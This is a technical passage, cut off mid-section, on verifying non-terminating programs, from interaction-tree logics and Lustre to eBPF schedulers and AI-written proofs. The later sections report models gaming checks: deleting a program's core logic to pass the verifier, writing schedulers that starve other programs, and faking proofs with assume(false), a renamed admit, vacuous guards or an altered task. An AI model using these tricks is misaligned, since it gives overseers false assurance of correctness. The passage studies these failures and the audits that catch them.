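Koh and colleagues used interaction trees to verify a small C server, but they proved only a safety theorem, which even a server that stopped immediately would satisfy. Their specification handles one client at a time, whereas the C program switches between clients and stores partial messages until the rest arrives. They therefore proved that any exchanges clients observe can be reordered into ones the specification allows. This rules out replying to half a message, or sending a stored message to two clients when it arrived only once.

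| System | What the liveness theorem guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| IronFleet's replicated service | A client that keeps asking gets a reply | Enough machines stay up, and messages eventually arrive on time |
| Anvil's controllers | The cluster reaches the described state and stays there | The description stops changing, crashes stop, and scheduling is fair |
| The C server | Nothing | – |

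A liveness theorem for the C server would require a network assumption like IronFleet's. It would also require a way to state "eventually" for interaction trees, which their library did not offer.

### Temporal logics for interaction trees

Ticl, published in October 2025, was designed to fill this gap for a close relative of interaction trees. These trees have an extra kind of node for a choice that neither the program nor the environment controls, such as the order in which two processes run.

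Older temporal logics usually describe endless runs of a whole system. Real programs consist of parts, many of which finish and pass a result to the next. Ticl therefore has one kind of formula for behaviour that may go on forever and another for parts that finish. The second kind can also specify the result. To prove that a two-part program eventually does something, one can prove that the first part finishes with a certain kind of result, and that the second part eventually does the thing when started from any such result.

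About 50 lemmas match the constructs of ordinary programs, such as loops and sequences, so the user doesn't have to work through the more than 20,000 lines of inductive and coinductive proof behind them. For an endless loop, the user supplies an invariant and shows that each round finishes and preserves it. To prove that something eventually happens, the user also supplies a measure that each round lowers. The round-robin scheduler took 137 lines of definitions and 362 lines of proof, including the small programming language and its rules.

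In a harder example, processes in a ring elect a leader. Each process nominates itself by sending its number, passes on any larger number it receives and drops any smaller one. A process that receives its own number has won and announces this. A single measure for the whole protocol would be awkward, because nominations and announcements make progress in different ways. Ticl lets the user choose an intermediate point, prove that the protocol reaches it, and then use a second measure to prove that it gets from there to the end. The proof assumes that no process or message fails.

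Ticl cannot express some liveness properties, a limitation it shares with the other standard temporal logics. It also lacks Iris's tools for reasoning about shared memory piece by piece. In February 2026 Ioannidis was porting Ticl to Lean.

iBuchi, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2026, works on interaction trees themselves. A specification resembles a regular expression and describes the permitted sequences of events. It offers three kinds of repetition: finitely often, forever, and forever with permission to stop after any round. The difference between them is what separates safety from liveness. To express that an event eventually happens, for instance, one allows finitely many other events, then requires the event, and then allows anything.

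Some requirements depend on what has happened so far. For example, a program should eventually free every piece of memory it allocates and never use a piece after freeing it. No single expression covers these requirements, because the pieces aren't known in advance. Yang and colleagues solve this with a function from events to new obligations. Allocating location 7 creates an obligation to free it eventually, and freeing it creates an obligation never to use it again.

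Yang and colleagues' example program reads numbers from the environment until it gets one other than 0, which may take forever. It then allocates memory, writes to it while counting down from a number the environment supplies, and frees it. The endless wait is harmless because the program has no memory to free yet. After the allocation, the countdown serves as the measure for proving that the program eventually frees the memory. The core of the framework is about 5,000 lines of Rocq. Its rules for loops are still less general than Yang and colleagues would like, and some proofs have to use coinduction directly.

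In iBuchi, a run satisfies a specification if the specification can match every event the run produces. A program that allocates memory and then takes silent steps forever, like `spin`, produces no further events, so it appears to meet the obligation to free the memory eventually. Ticl rules such programs out by requiring a next move. A liveness proof in iBuchi therefore also needs a proof that the program never falls silent forever.

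## Bounding the time and memory of each step

Productivity sets no limit on how long a program takes to produce its next output or how much memory it uses. Take a controller that reads a sensor every 10 milliseconds and outputs the average of all readings so far. This version keeps every reading in a list:

```
average (log, r) = (mean (r :: log), r :: log)
```

The step function terminates for every list and every reading, so a total language accepts it, and unfolding it gives a productive controller. But each reading takes 8 bytes and 100 arrive every second, so the list grows by about 69 MB a day and fills 1 GB in about two weeks. The controller would fall behind well before that, because it adds up the whole list at every step. If one addition takes a nanosecond, ten million additions take the full 10 milliseconds between readings. The list reaches that length after about 28 hours, and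 every output after that is late.

A controller that computes an average from just the sum of the readings and their number produces the same outputs as one that stores every reading. The two controllers are therefore bisimilar, and no theorem about their outputs can distinguish them, so bounding time and memory takes a different kind of check.

### One bounded reaction per tick

In a synchronous language, the second controller is easy to write and the first is impossible. Engineers write safety-critical control software in Lustre and Scade 6, the best-known synchronous languages. A program consists of equations between streams. At each clock tick, the compiled program reads the inputs, computes one reaction and writes the outputs. Bourke, Jeanmaire and Pouzet explain in *Functional Stream Semantics for a Synchronous Block-Diagram Compiler* that the compilers produce code that runs in bounded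 time and memory.

A three-equation example from Patiachvili (2025), in *Inlining in a Verified Synchronous Language Compiler*, happens to be the second controller:

```
node count_up(inc : int) returns (sum : int; mean : float);
var n : int;
let
  mean = sum / n;
  n    = (0 fby n) + 1;
  sum  = (0 fby sum) + inc;
tel
```

A node in Lustre is a function on streams. `0 fby n`, read "0 followed by n", is 0 at the first tick and the previous value of `n` at every later tick. The order of the equations doesn't matter.

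Compiling this node by hand takes three steps. First, each `fby` needs a memory cell for the previous value, so the state consists of two numbers, both starting at 0. Next, we put the equations in an order in which each value is ready before another equation uses it, which moves `mean` to the end. Finally, we store the new `n` and `sum` for the next tick. The result is a step function:

```
start = (0, 0)

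step ((oldN, oldSum), inc) = ((sum, mean), (n, sum))
    where n    = oldN + 1
          sum  = oldSum + inc
          mean = sum / n
```

With the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 2, it runs like this:

| Tick | `inc` | State before | `n` | `sum` | `mean` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | (2, 4) | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | (3, 9) | 4 | 11 | 2.75 |

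Every tick costs two additions and a division. With 32-bit integers the state takes 8 bytes, on the first day and a year later.

A 32-bit integer uses a fixed amount of memory, but it eventually overflows. At 100 ticks a second, `n` turns negative after about 249 days and gets back to 0 after about 497 days, when the node divides by zero. A total language with unbounded natural numbers avoids this fault, but its numbers slowly take up more memory.

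### Causality and the verified compiler Vélus

A Lustre compiler cannot order the equations if a variable depends on its own value at the same tick. The equation `x = x + 1` has no solution, and every stream solves `x = x`. The equation `x = (1 + x) / 2` has one solution, 1, but the program would have to do algebra to find it. The compiler rejects all three. It accepts `x = 0 fby (x + 1)`, which counts upwards from 0, because the `x` on the right of `fby` is the value from the previous tick.

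This causality check serves the same purpose as Rocq's guardedness check, with `fby` in place of the constructor. Bourke and colleagues proved in Rocq that if a node passes the check and its inputs never end, its outputs never end.

Lustre handles `filter` with the operator `when`, which keeps a stream's values at the ticks where a condition is true and puts a mark meaning "absent" at all other ticks. The equation `x = 42 when false` is therefore legal and defines a stream that is absent forever. The absent marks resemble the silent steps of an interaction tree, except that each one takes exactly one tick, so the rest of the program never waits for a search to end.

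Lustre compilers for embedded systems also reject nodes that call themselves, because such nodes can't in general run in bounded time and memory. For instance, restarting a node when a signal arrives can be defined recursively, with each restart creating a new copy of the node. To keep memory bounded, a compiler would have to detect that the program never needs the old copy again. Scade 6 and Vélus instead provide restarting as a built-in operation.

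Vélus is a Lustre compiler with a correctness proof in Rocq. It translates a program into a subset of C, which the verified compiler CompCert turns into assembly code. Bourke, Pesin and Pouzet extended it to state machines, which engineers use for controllers with several modes. The correctness theorem guarantees that the assembly program alternates forever between reading inputs and writing the outputs that the equations specify.

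The theorem assumes that no run-time error occurs, and `count_up` shows why that matters. Vélus now includes a simple check that guarantees the absence of such errors. It forbids conversions from floating-point numbers to integers and requires every integer divisor to be a constant other than 0 and −1 and every bit shift to be by a constant amount smaller than the word size. If a program fails the check, Vélus prints a warning and leaves the proof to the programmer.

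The proof contains an example of productivity without a time bound. Bourke and colleagues use stream functions to describe the meaning of Lustre programs. Rocq can run these functions in principle, but computing the first few elements of a simple stream can take hours.

The theorem doesn't bound running time, so the synchronous approach needs a final, separate analysis of the compiled step. Tools such as AbsInt's aiT use a model of the processor's caches and pipeline to compute an upper limit on the machine code's running time. Measuring the step on a test bench isn't enough, because the slowest case may not come up. The analysis works well on code compiled from Lustre because that code has no recursion or unbounded loops. If the limit for the whole step is below 10 milliseconds, the controller meets every deadline, provided that the processor model is right and nothing else delays the program.

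### Types that stop old inputs from piling up

Functional reactive programming also describes programs as functions on streams, but it allows functions as values and streams of streams, which Lustre leaves out. That freedom makes it easy to keep old data by accident. Here is a function that repeats its argument forever, in the notation of the later modality:

```
repeat x = x :: delay (repeat x)
```

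If `x` is a number, the program has to remember one number. But if `x` is the stream of sensor readings starting now, then a million ticks later `repeat` must still output the stream that began with the first reading. The program therefore has to keep all million readings, even though nothing in the code looks like a growing list.

In 2013 Neelakantan Krishnaswami showed how types can prevent this, and in 2019 Patrick Bahr, Christian Graulund and Rasmus Møgelberg developed the idea into a simpler language called Simply RaTT. In Simply RaTT, a type is stable if its values are safe to keep. The type of numbers is stable, but stream types are not. Function types aren't stable either, because a function may contain a hidden reference to a stream. Inside `delay`, a program may use an ordinary value from outside only if its type is stable. The checker therefore accepts `repeat` for numbers and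 rejects it for streams.

The rule lets a running program free memory without checking whether anything still refers to it. The program has one storage area for the current step and another for the next, and `delay` puts its postponed computation into the second. When the clock ticks, the program deletes the entire old area. The main theorem about Simply RaTT is that a well-typed program never tries to access anything it has deleted.

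Bahr's Rattus brings these types to Haskell. Haskell normally postpones a computation until something needs the result, so a running total can turn into a long chain of pending additions. Rattus avoids this by computing the current step's values immediately. Async RaTT, from 2023, drops the single clock, which suits programs whose inputs arrive at unrelated times, such as key presses and network messages.

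However, these types wouldn't catch the controller at the start of the section. A list of numbers is ordinary data and safe to keep, so a program may make it longer at every step. The types rule out only the leaks that the programmer didn't write explicitly, and they don't limit how long a step takes. The synchronous languages remain the better choice for a hard limit on both memory and time, though they are much smaller.

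### Bounded handlers inside the kernel's loop

Linux uses a similar division of labour on ordinary computers. Its eBPF system lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, which runs them whenever a certain event occurs. Before a program can run, a verifier checks every path through it to ensure that it uses memory safely and terminates.

The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* gives the main limits. The verifier explores at most 1 million instructions, and a program gets 512 bytes of stack for its local data. A program loaded by an unprivileged user may contain at most 4,096 instructions. Other limits depend on the verifier's internals, and the documentation says the only way to find out whether the verifier will accept a program is to try loading it.

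Originally the verifier allowed no loops. Alden (2025) recounts in *A possible path for cancelable BPF programs* that kernel developers gradually loosened the limits because people found long, complicated programs useful. One addition was `bpf_loop`, a kernel function that repeats a piece of code up to about 8 million times. Calls can be nested, so two levels allow about 70 trillion repetitions, which would take almost 20 hours at a nanosecond each. Such a program is certain to end, but not soon enough to help the person using the machine. According to the Linux Plumbers Conference's *When BPF programs need to die* (2023), people had already used `bpf_loop` to stall the kernel.

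Stopping a slow program partway through is hard because the program may hold a lock that other parts of the kernel need. Alden describes an experimental patch that records what each program holds, so that the kernel could release everything before stopping the program.

Since version 6.12, Linux has let eBPF programs decide which task runs next, through a framework called sched_ext. The programmer writes a set of handlers, and the kernel supplies the endless loop. In outline, the Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class* gives this loop for each task:

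```
while the task uses this scheduler:
    select_cpu         suggest a processor for the waking task
    while the task is ready to run:
        enqueue        put the task in a queue
        dispatch       move it to a free processor's queue
        run the task until its time slice ends
```

The handlers correspond to a step function, and the kernel's loop corresponds to the step function's driver. The verifier checks each handler separately, so it can't determine whether `dispatch` will ever choose a particular task. An eBPF version of `greedy`, the scheduler that starves client B, would pass verification.

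The kernel has a watchdog for this. Vernet (2023), in the patch that introduced it, calls failing to run ready tasks for too long the most common and critical way for such a scheduler to misbehave. The kernel records when each task becomes ready, and the watchdog periodically scans the waiting tasks. If one has waited too long, the kernel removes the scheduler and returns all tasks to the default scheduler. A separate check makes sure the watchdog itself isn't stuck. In Vernet's sample log, the kernel disables a scheduler because a system process had not run for 6.478 seconds.

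A scheduler's author can set the time limit, but comments in the kernel's source code give 30 seconds as both the default and the maximum (Heo, 2025). The watchdog thus replaces the liveness property "every ready task eventually runs" with a deadline that the kernel can check while the scheduler runs. With a 30-second limit, the watchdog would not stop a scheduler that lets a task run once every 29 seconds, however long this continues.

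### Schedulers written by language models

Researchers have started to let language models write schedulers because sched_ext limits the damage a bad one can do. Two projects show what each check contributes.

The first is SchedCP, which Zheng, Hu and colleagues described in *Towards Agentic OS* in September 2025. They began by asking a coding agent, Claude Code, to write a simple first-come, first-served scheduler in an empty folder. Only one of three attempts worked. That attempt took 33 minutes and cost $6, and on some workloads the scheduler was slower than the Linux default. The agent also needed full administrator rights and could have crashed the machine during testing.

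SchedCP gives the agent tools instead of those rights. The agent studies the workload, then configures an existing scheduler, modifies one or writes a new one. Each candidate has to get through three checks:

1. The kernel's eBPF verifier.
2. A static analysis that looks for scheduling faults, such as starvation and unfairness.
3. A trial run in a small virtual machine.

A scheduler that passes goes into use on a trial basis, and SchedCP removes it if performance drops. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many schedulers each check rejected, and they don't explain how the second check detects starvation.

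SchedCP's largest gains came from choosing well among schedulers that people had written. The Linux kernel compiled 1.79 times as fast after the agent tried one existing scheduler and then switched to another. The agent also wrote a new scheduler for batches of 39 short jobs and one long one. It started the longest job first, which reduced the average delay by 20%. Generating the scheduler took 2.5 minutes and cost $0.45. Running the longest job first is sensible for a fixed batch, but it could starve short jobs on a server where long ones keep arriving.

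The second project, *MorphSched* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), writes a new scheduler for every combination of machine and workload. It first measures the workload under the default scheduler. A language model, GPT-5.5 in the main experiments, then writes a plan in a structured format, defines the interface between the kernel part and the control program, and generates the two parts separately. If the code doesn't compile or load, the model repairs it. If the code runs but is too slow, the model changes the plan.

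A scheduler can easily speed up one program by starving the others. Zhang and colleagues treat this as reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers intended. MorphSched therefore accepts a scheduler only if the main program reaches its target and the background program keeps a required share of its former throughput. In one test, the database Redis competed with a program that only kept the processors busy. Under the accepted scheduler, 99% of Redis requests finished within 10.9 milliseconds, down from 14.1, while the competing program kept 89% of its throughput.

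The main program did better than under the default scheduler in all 120 configurations, by 26.5% on average. Zhang and colleagues also counted the outcomes for 69 candidates in a selection of cases. Twelve (about a sixth) failed to compile or to pass the verifier, 33 (nearly half) passed both but missed their performance targets when MorphSched measured them, and 24 were good enough.

| Fault in a scheduler | What can catch it |
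|---|---|
| A handler that loops forever or reads memory it shouldn't | The verifier, before the scheduler runs |
| A task that waits longer than 30 seconds | The watchdog, while the scheduler runs |
| A background program that gets a tenth of its former share | A test that measures that program |

MorphSched's tests measure one main program and at most one competitor. Only the watchdog and any precautions the model included protect the other tasks on the machine. Zhang and colleagues say that their checks do not prove correctness, and that production use would need stronger static analysis and longer stress tests.

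### What the eBPF verifier rejects

In a third project, *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 936 reports of verifier rejections from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the kernel's own tests, and reproduced 235 rejections on one version of Linux. In 191 of them, the program had a bug. These bugs fall into 12 groups, such as reading a network packet without checking its length or using a pointer that may be null. None of the groups is about endless loops. At least in this sample, programmers struggled with memory safety rather than termination.

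In the other 44 cases, or 19%, the source code was correct. Sometimes the compiler had rearranged the code so that the verifier could no longer track a pointer, and in 12 cases the verifier was at fault. As with Rocq's guardedness test, the error message is a poor guide to what is wrong, and the most frequent message covered nine kinds of bug.

Zheng and colleagues then gave language models 75 rejected programs to repair, each with the verifier's log and one attempt. A repair counted only if it loaded and also passed tests of what the program was meant to do:

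| Result of the repair | Qwen3.6 27B | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed everything | 22 | 28 |
| Passed the verifier but failed the tests | 31 | 36 |
| Didn't compile or didn't pass the verifier | 22 | 11 |

Neither model is among the strongest of 2026, and a clearer error message raised each model's successful repairs to 38. Still, with the ordinary log, more than half of the repairs that passed the verifier were wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe one way this happens, in which the model removes the program's core logic and so leaves nothing for the verifier to reject.

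## Checking never-ending programs written by AI

If nobody has told a verifier what a program is for, the verifier can't object when a model "repairs" the program by deleting its core logic. Any procedure for running AI-written programs should therefore begin with people writing down what they want. For the scheduler that serves two clients, A and B, they might fix this much before asking a model for anything:

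```
Waiting = the set of clients that have a request ready
Choice  = A, B or nobody

start   : State
step    : State × Waiting → Choice × State

safe    : the scheduler never serves a client that isn't waiting
live    : if a waiting client doesn't give up, the scheduler
          eventually serves it
```

The model defines `State`, writes `start` and `step`, and proves `safe` and `live` about the endless run that `unfold` makes from them. The gatekeeper checks that `step` always returns and that both proofs are correct. If so, the driver loop, which people wrote and read beforehand, calls `step` on every iteration.

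If the statement leaves out a property or a definition, the model may have an easy way to pass. A scheduler that never chooses anyone satisfies `safe`, and only `live` excludes it. If the model could define `Waiting` itself, it could pick a type with no values. There would then be no inputs and no runs, and both theorems would hold for every `step`.

### Where the specification comes from

Many engineers already have specifications they could reuse. Engineers at Amazon and MongoDB, for example, describe distributed systems in TLA+, a language built on Lamport's temporal logic of actions. A TLA+ specification lists the possible starting states, the possible moves and usually some fairness assumptions. It also lists properties that every run should have. The standard tool checks these properties by exploring every state, so it can handle only small configurations.

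In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) had language models write proofs instead. They collected 16,459 pairs, each a specification and one property, from 838 public repositories and translated them in two ways into Verus, the Rust verifier behind Anvil. In one, a program called TranSpec applies fixed rules. In the other, a language model translates the pairs and a second model reviews the translation.

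| | TranSpec | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs attempted | 16,459 | 16,459 |
| TranSpec couldn't translate | 10,389 | – |
| The model judged the property unprovable | – | 2,851 |
| Verus accepted an empty proof | 145 | 1,235 |
| Lost for other reasons | 765 | 21 |
| Usable proof tasks | 5,160 | 12,352 |
| Proved | 3,094 | 492 of 500 tried |

Neither translation is guaranteed to mean the same as the original. When Strelbytska and colleagues compared the two versions of some tasks, they found a pair with opposite claims about a deliberately faulty specification. They also had to watch for invented assumptions, since an extra assumption makes a theorem weaker and easier to prove.

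A faithful translation doesn't help if the original is wrong. One specification described a protocol in which a group of machines elects a leader, and the property was that no two machines lead in the same term. The model writing the proof declared the property false and produced a ten-step run that ended with two leaders. The reviewing model retraced the run and found that its first step was impossible. To start an election, a machine has to contact all the others, and with three machines the specification expressed this as two equations for the messages in transit after the step:

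```
messages' = messages ∪ {a request to b}
messages' = messages ∪ {a request to c}
```

Both equations can't be true at once, so with three or more machines no election ever starts. The first model then proved the theorem after all, but the proof is worthless because it relies on a similar mistake elsewhere in the specification. That mistake prevents any machine in a group of two or more from becoming a candidate, and without candidates there can't be two leaders.

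A verifier is right to accept such a proof, but checking liveness exposes the fault. The same specification also requires that some machine eventually become leader, and with three or more machines every run violates that requirement. Because a system that does nothing is perfectly safe, people who care only about safety should still ask for at least one liveness theorem.

### Proofs about endless runs

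The models proved 60% of TranSpec's usable tasks. The success rate in the sample of 500 was much higher, at 492, but Strelbytska and colleagues drew those 500 from pairs that they had already proved in TranSpec's version. Four of the eight failures came from faults at the model's provider, and those tasks succeeded when rerun. So the sample shows that a property provable in one translation is nearly always provable in the other, but we can infer little from it about the other 11,852 tasks.

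Liveness properties were the hardest to prove. In TranSpec's version, the models proved 65% of the invariants (properties that hold in every reachable state) but only 38% of the liveness properties. Some of the unproved properties may be false. Strelbytska and colleagues say they can't reliably tell a false property from one that is too hard to prove.

A proof cost about $2 in model fees, slightly more with the model-written translation. Much of the extra effort went into triggers, which are hints for the automatic solver inside Verus. A statement about all runs covers infinitely many cases, so the solver can't try them all, and a trigger specifies which expressions should prompt it to try a particular case. A badly chosen trigger can make the solver run forever. Two thirds of the proofs from the model-written translation hit at least one trigger error while being written, compared with 8%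 of those from TranSpec's.

To compare language models directly, Strelbytska and colleagues chose 40 tasks, ten of each of four kinds, and gave both translations to eleven models. Each model had three attempts at a task and could run the verifier up to ten times per attempt. The highest possible score in each cell below is 110 (11 models × 10 tasks).

| Kind of property | TranSpec | Language model's translation |
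|---|---|---|
| Variables keep the right types | 73 | 75 |
| Other invariants | 75 | 75 |
| Other safety properties | 76 | 78 |
| Liveness | 58 | 62 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol-pro solved every task in both translations, and Opus 5 did so on every attempt. An Opus model had written the proofs that showed these tasks were provable, so Opus 5's perfect score is partly a result of how the tasks were chosen, an advantage GPT-5.6-sol-pro did not have.

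Liveness made the most difference among the mid-performing models. On TranSpec's version, GPT-5.6-terra solved all ten invariant tasks but only four of the ten liveness tasks. Task length doesn't explain this, since the liveness tasks were within 2% of the length of the safety tasks. Trigger errors explain some of it. They ended 24% of attempts at liveness tasks that a model never solved, compared with 6% to 11% for other kinds of unsolved tasks.

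All these theorems are about specifications rather than running programs. In terms of the scheduler, the models proved `live` for a description of the allowed moves, but nobody has yet connected that description to a `step`. Strelbytska and colleagues leave making that connection to future work.

### Producing the program too

In reactive synthesis, the user supplies only a temporal formula, and a tool generates the whole program. The program's inputs and outputs are on/off signals, and the program itself is a step function with finitely many states. Logic-based tools have done this for years without a language model.

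*Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) compares one such tool, ltlsynt, with GPT-5 on 433 solvable specifications from a 2025 competition. ltlsynt solved 396, in 4.6 seconds on average. GPT-5 had one attempt at each specification and solved 229, taking 107 seconds on average when it succeeded. ltlsynt solved 143 specifications that no language model in the comparison solved.

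GPT-5 is a 2025 model and had one try without feedback, so these figures are a poor guide to how the models of late 2026 perform. The result for ltlsynt is likely to stay relevant for longer. If a controller is small enough for its specification to fit this format, an ordinary program can produce it quickly and correctly, and the gatekeeper doesn't need code from an untrusted author.

The experiment also had to guard against a peculiar way of cheating. Suppose the formula is

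```
always (request → eventually grant)
```

and the machine has no move from its starting state. Temporal formulas describe endless runs, and this machine has none, so no run violates the formula. A model checker, which examines a machine's possible runs, would then report that the formula holds. Egolf and colleagues therefore ran their model checker, nuXmv, with an option called `-ctt`, which verifies that every state has a next state. The temporal logic Ticl requires a next move for the same reason. A total step function needs no such check, because it must return a new state for every state and input.

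Much larger programs are now possible. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) begins with seven specifications of a key-value store that keeps copies of its data on several machines. The specifications differ in what clients may observe. Under "read your writes", a client that writes a value and then reads it back must get that value or a newer one. Under the more demanding "causal consistency", a client that sees a write must also have seen the writes it depends on.

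The program consists of short terminating functions. For instance, one applies a write to a machine's state, and another, called a guard, decides whether the machine is ready for that write. A trusted runtime calls the functions as messages arrive. This is again a step function with a driver, but the step function is split into several parts.

Language models write the functions and the Rocq proof together. They can leave marked gaps in both, and Rocq checks every partial version. When a proof gets stuck, the system can go back and redesign the program. Its first design of a store for a published specification of causal consistency kept each machine's data in one large object, so a crucial lemma had to cover every message on every machine at once, and the models couldn't prove it. The next design gave each key its own entry, which split the lemma into manageable cases. The finished store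 has about 100 lines of code and 2,937 lines of proof.

Of 21 runs, three for each of seven specifications, 20 succeeded. On average, a specification took 6.9 hours and cost $106. The published specification took 10 hours and cost $148, while experts had originally needed 9 to 12 months. With the same budget and models from the same year, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code each succeeded on only two of the seven specifications.

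The theorem guarantees that the specification allows every sequence of events clients can observe. It does not cover liveness, and Agarwal and colleagues report no proof that a write eventually takes effect. Like the theorem about the small C server, their theorem also holds for a program that does nothing.

### Ordinary functions and corecursive ones

Functions that return a result are easier for language models to write and verify than programs that run forever. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) used 423 Lean specifications of such functions, including arithmetic on very long numbers and operations on data structures. GPT-5.4 produced a verified program for 95.0% of them with a limit of 50 calls per specification, and for 60.3% with a limit of 10. A reported success rate should therefore include the call limit.

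A scheduler's `step` is a function of this sort. A never-ending program is harder because it also requires proofs of theorems such as `live`, but even these proofs seem to be getting easier for the strongest models.

None of the works cited here tests whether models can write corecursive definitions that a productivity checker accepts. Fang, Yao and Xiong (2026) come closest in *A Learning Method for Symbolic Systems Using Large Language Models*, where a model extracted reusable proof steps from Rocq's standard library. One of these steps helped an automatic prover with a theorem about infinite trees, which says that two trees that match at every step have the same label at the end of any path. However, people had already defined the trees, and the proof step was ordinary induction, which works here because a path is finite. Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025), in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness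 of LLMs in Verification with Proof Assistants*, chose projects without interaction trees to keep their experiments simple.

This gap matters mainly when someone asks a model to write streams or interaction trees directly, because if they ask for a step function instead, the library supplies `unfold`.

### Faked proofs and vacuous programs

Agarwal and colleagues also ran their system without its final audit, so a file that looked correct was enough. Only 7 of the 21 runs ended with a genuine proof. Nine left gaps or axioms in the proof, and five proved the theorem for a program that did nothing useful. For example, one store had a guard that refused every write, which made the theorem trivially true.

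An author can fake a proof with declarations that switch checking off. In Verus, `assume(false)` adds a false assumption, from which anything can be proved. Strelbytska and colleagues list versions that a search for the word `assume` would miss, in which a macro generates the forbidden line or the author imports `admit`, which accepts the current goal without proof, under the name `shh`. They reject any such declaration that appears in the submission but not in the original task. Yao does much the same for Lean.

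The other way to cheat is to change the task. Before it accepts a proof, the TLA-Verus gatekeeper compares the submission with the original and allows only additions, so definitions, function bodies and theorem statements must stay identical. In the test of eleven models, each model returned only the body of the proof, and a script put it back into the original file. Among the attempts at tasks that a model never solved, at most 1% ended with a proof that verified only because the model had altered the task. On an older benchmark of short functions, where models returned the whole file, the figure was 5%.

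These checks are useless if the model can bypass them. Coding agents often run with administrator rights, so an agent could copy its unfinished proof into the official version. Strelbytska and colleagues run the prover, the reviewer and the gatekeeper under separate accounts on the same machine. The prover can ask for a check, a review or a merge, but only the gatekeeper's account can change the official version. The gatekeeper also signs a log of every verdict, which the prover can read but not edit.

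Vacuous programs are harder to catch because nothing in the proof is fake. The audit by Agarwal and colleagues looks for five patterns that they had seen in earlier runs:

- a write that always returns the same acceptable constant,
- a guard that allows every read,
- a guard that refuses every write,
- a main theorem about an empty set of cases,
- an update that throws away its data and returns the initial state.

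The check is quick and needs no model, but it could miss a slightly different trick. For example, a guard that accepts a thousand writes and refuses all later ones fits none of the five descriptions. A theorem that every write eventually takes effect would rule out both that guard and the one that always refuses, without anyone having to think of them first.

### What can still fail when the program runs

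Once the proof has passed, Rocq translates the store into OCaml, and the runtime connects it to the network. Agarwal and colleagues have to trust the translation, the OCaml compiler, the runtime and the hardware. The runtime came from an earlier project, and before it would work they had to fix a bug in its network code that no theorem about the store could have revealed.

The theorem also doesn't limit how long the store takes. Expert-written reference programs for two of the specifications exceeded the three-minute limit at every workload tested. They represent the stored data as a function, and every write wraps another layer around it, which later operations have to unwrap. The controller that keeps every sensor reading has the same kind of fault. The models had instructions to keep the state bounded, and the system timed each finished program on real machines. The models' stores for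 these two specifications handled about 140,000 to 150,000 operations a second. Someone who uses this procedure should therefore put a resource limit in the requirements alongside `safe` and `live`.

### Would stronger provers make restricted languages unnecessary?

A total language rejects some good programs, but its checker can verify termination without help. This trade-off is less attractive if a model can prove that almost any correct program terminates and responds. A gatekeeper could then accept programs in an ordinary language, provided that each came with a proof. This is no longer far-fetched, since the system built by Agarwal and colleagues solved 838 of 849 proof tasks taken from Rust systems such as operating-system kernels and memory allocators.

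The argument is strong for existing code. Nobody is going to rewrite every large Rust system as a step function in Rocq, so a proof about the code as it stands is much more useful than a recommendation to rewrite it.

It is weaker for new programs, mainly because when no proof arrives, the person waiting can't tell whether the program is wrong or the model ran out of budget. A termination or guardedness check always gives a result. It may reject a good program, but it does so at once and for a reason found in the program's text, so the model can rewrite the program and try again.

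Checking also has to be predictable, and how predictable it is depends on the tool. Finding the proof for the published key-value store took 10 hours, but Rocq can rebuild the whole project in 12 to 17 seconds. Other tools are less predictable. Of the 361 machines that GPT-5 proposed to Egolf and colleagues, 41 were still unresolved after a new ten-minute nuXmv run on each. In Verus, a plausible but wrong proof can take the solver far longer to check than a correct one, so Strelbytska and colleagues stop it after five minutes. They also have to use one fixed version of Verus, because a later release rejects every task in their collection, whatever the proof.

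Stronger provers are also better at finding flaws in a proof checker, like the ones OpenAI's models found in Lean's kernel, so a small checker with simple rules becomes more valuable as provers improve.

The restriction adds little work for a capable model, which can write a scheduler as `step` as easily as a loop and then concentrate on `safe` and `live`. The key-value stores already follow this pattern, because Rocq rejects any function it can't verify as terminating, and the models can't prove anything about a function until Rocq accepts it.

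## Checking the loop that runs a language-model agent

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop. In each round, the program sends the model a log of the work so far, runs the tool named in the model's reply, such as one that reads a file or searches the web, and adds the result to the log. People usually write this short loop by hand. A checker can verify the loop even though nobody can check the model's answers in advance.

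As an interaction tree, whose nodes are requests to the environment, the loop looks like this:

```
agent log =
    Vis (AskModel log) (λ action →
    Vis (RunTool action) (λ result →
    agent (log ++ [action, result])))
```

The model is part of the environment, like the client of the counter server. When the model returns an action, the loop passes it to a tool. When the tool returns a result, the loop adds two entries to the log and queries the model again. In both cases the loop reaches its next request after a small, finite amount of work, so by induction it reaches a next request after any number of responses, whatever they contain. A guardedness checker also accepts the definition, because the recursive call is under `Vis`.

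The argument holds only if every answer is an `Action`. Models produce text, so the loop needs a terminating parser that turns unreadable text into an action such as `Invalid`, to which the tool replies with an error message. Every call must also return. A model provider can go offline and a tool can hang, so the driver should set a time limit and supply the answer `TimedOut` when a call exceeds it.

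### What a productive agent can still do

A run in which the model outputs the same file-read request every round is still productive. The driver could stop an agent that repeats a request three times, but that test would miss a model that rewords the same web search each time.

The log grows with every round. If each round adds 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and providers bill for), the hundredth call sends about 200,000 tokens, and the first hundred calls send about 10 million in total. Since a model can read only a limited amount at once, the loop must eventually shorten the log. A checker can verify that the shortened log stays below a fixed length, but not that it still contains what the model needs.

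Productivity also places no restriction on the actions, so a request to delete every file counts as a node like any other. The programmer can make the loop block certain actions, and can then prove that it never passes them on, whatever the model outputs. Whether the permitted actions are chosen sensibly still depends on the model.

### Loops without a limit

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which an agent can keep repeating state-growing or costly actions, such as calls to models, tools or other agents, with no effective limit. An exit that depends on the model's answer does not count as a limit, because the model may never give that answer.

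One of their cases comes from NVIDIA's published code for a virtual assistant. Translated into an interaction tree and simplified, it reads:

```
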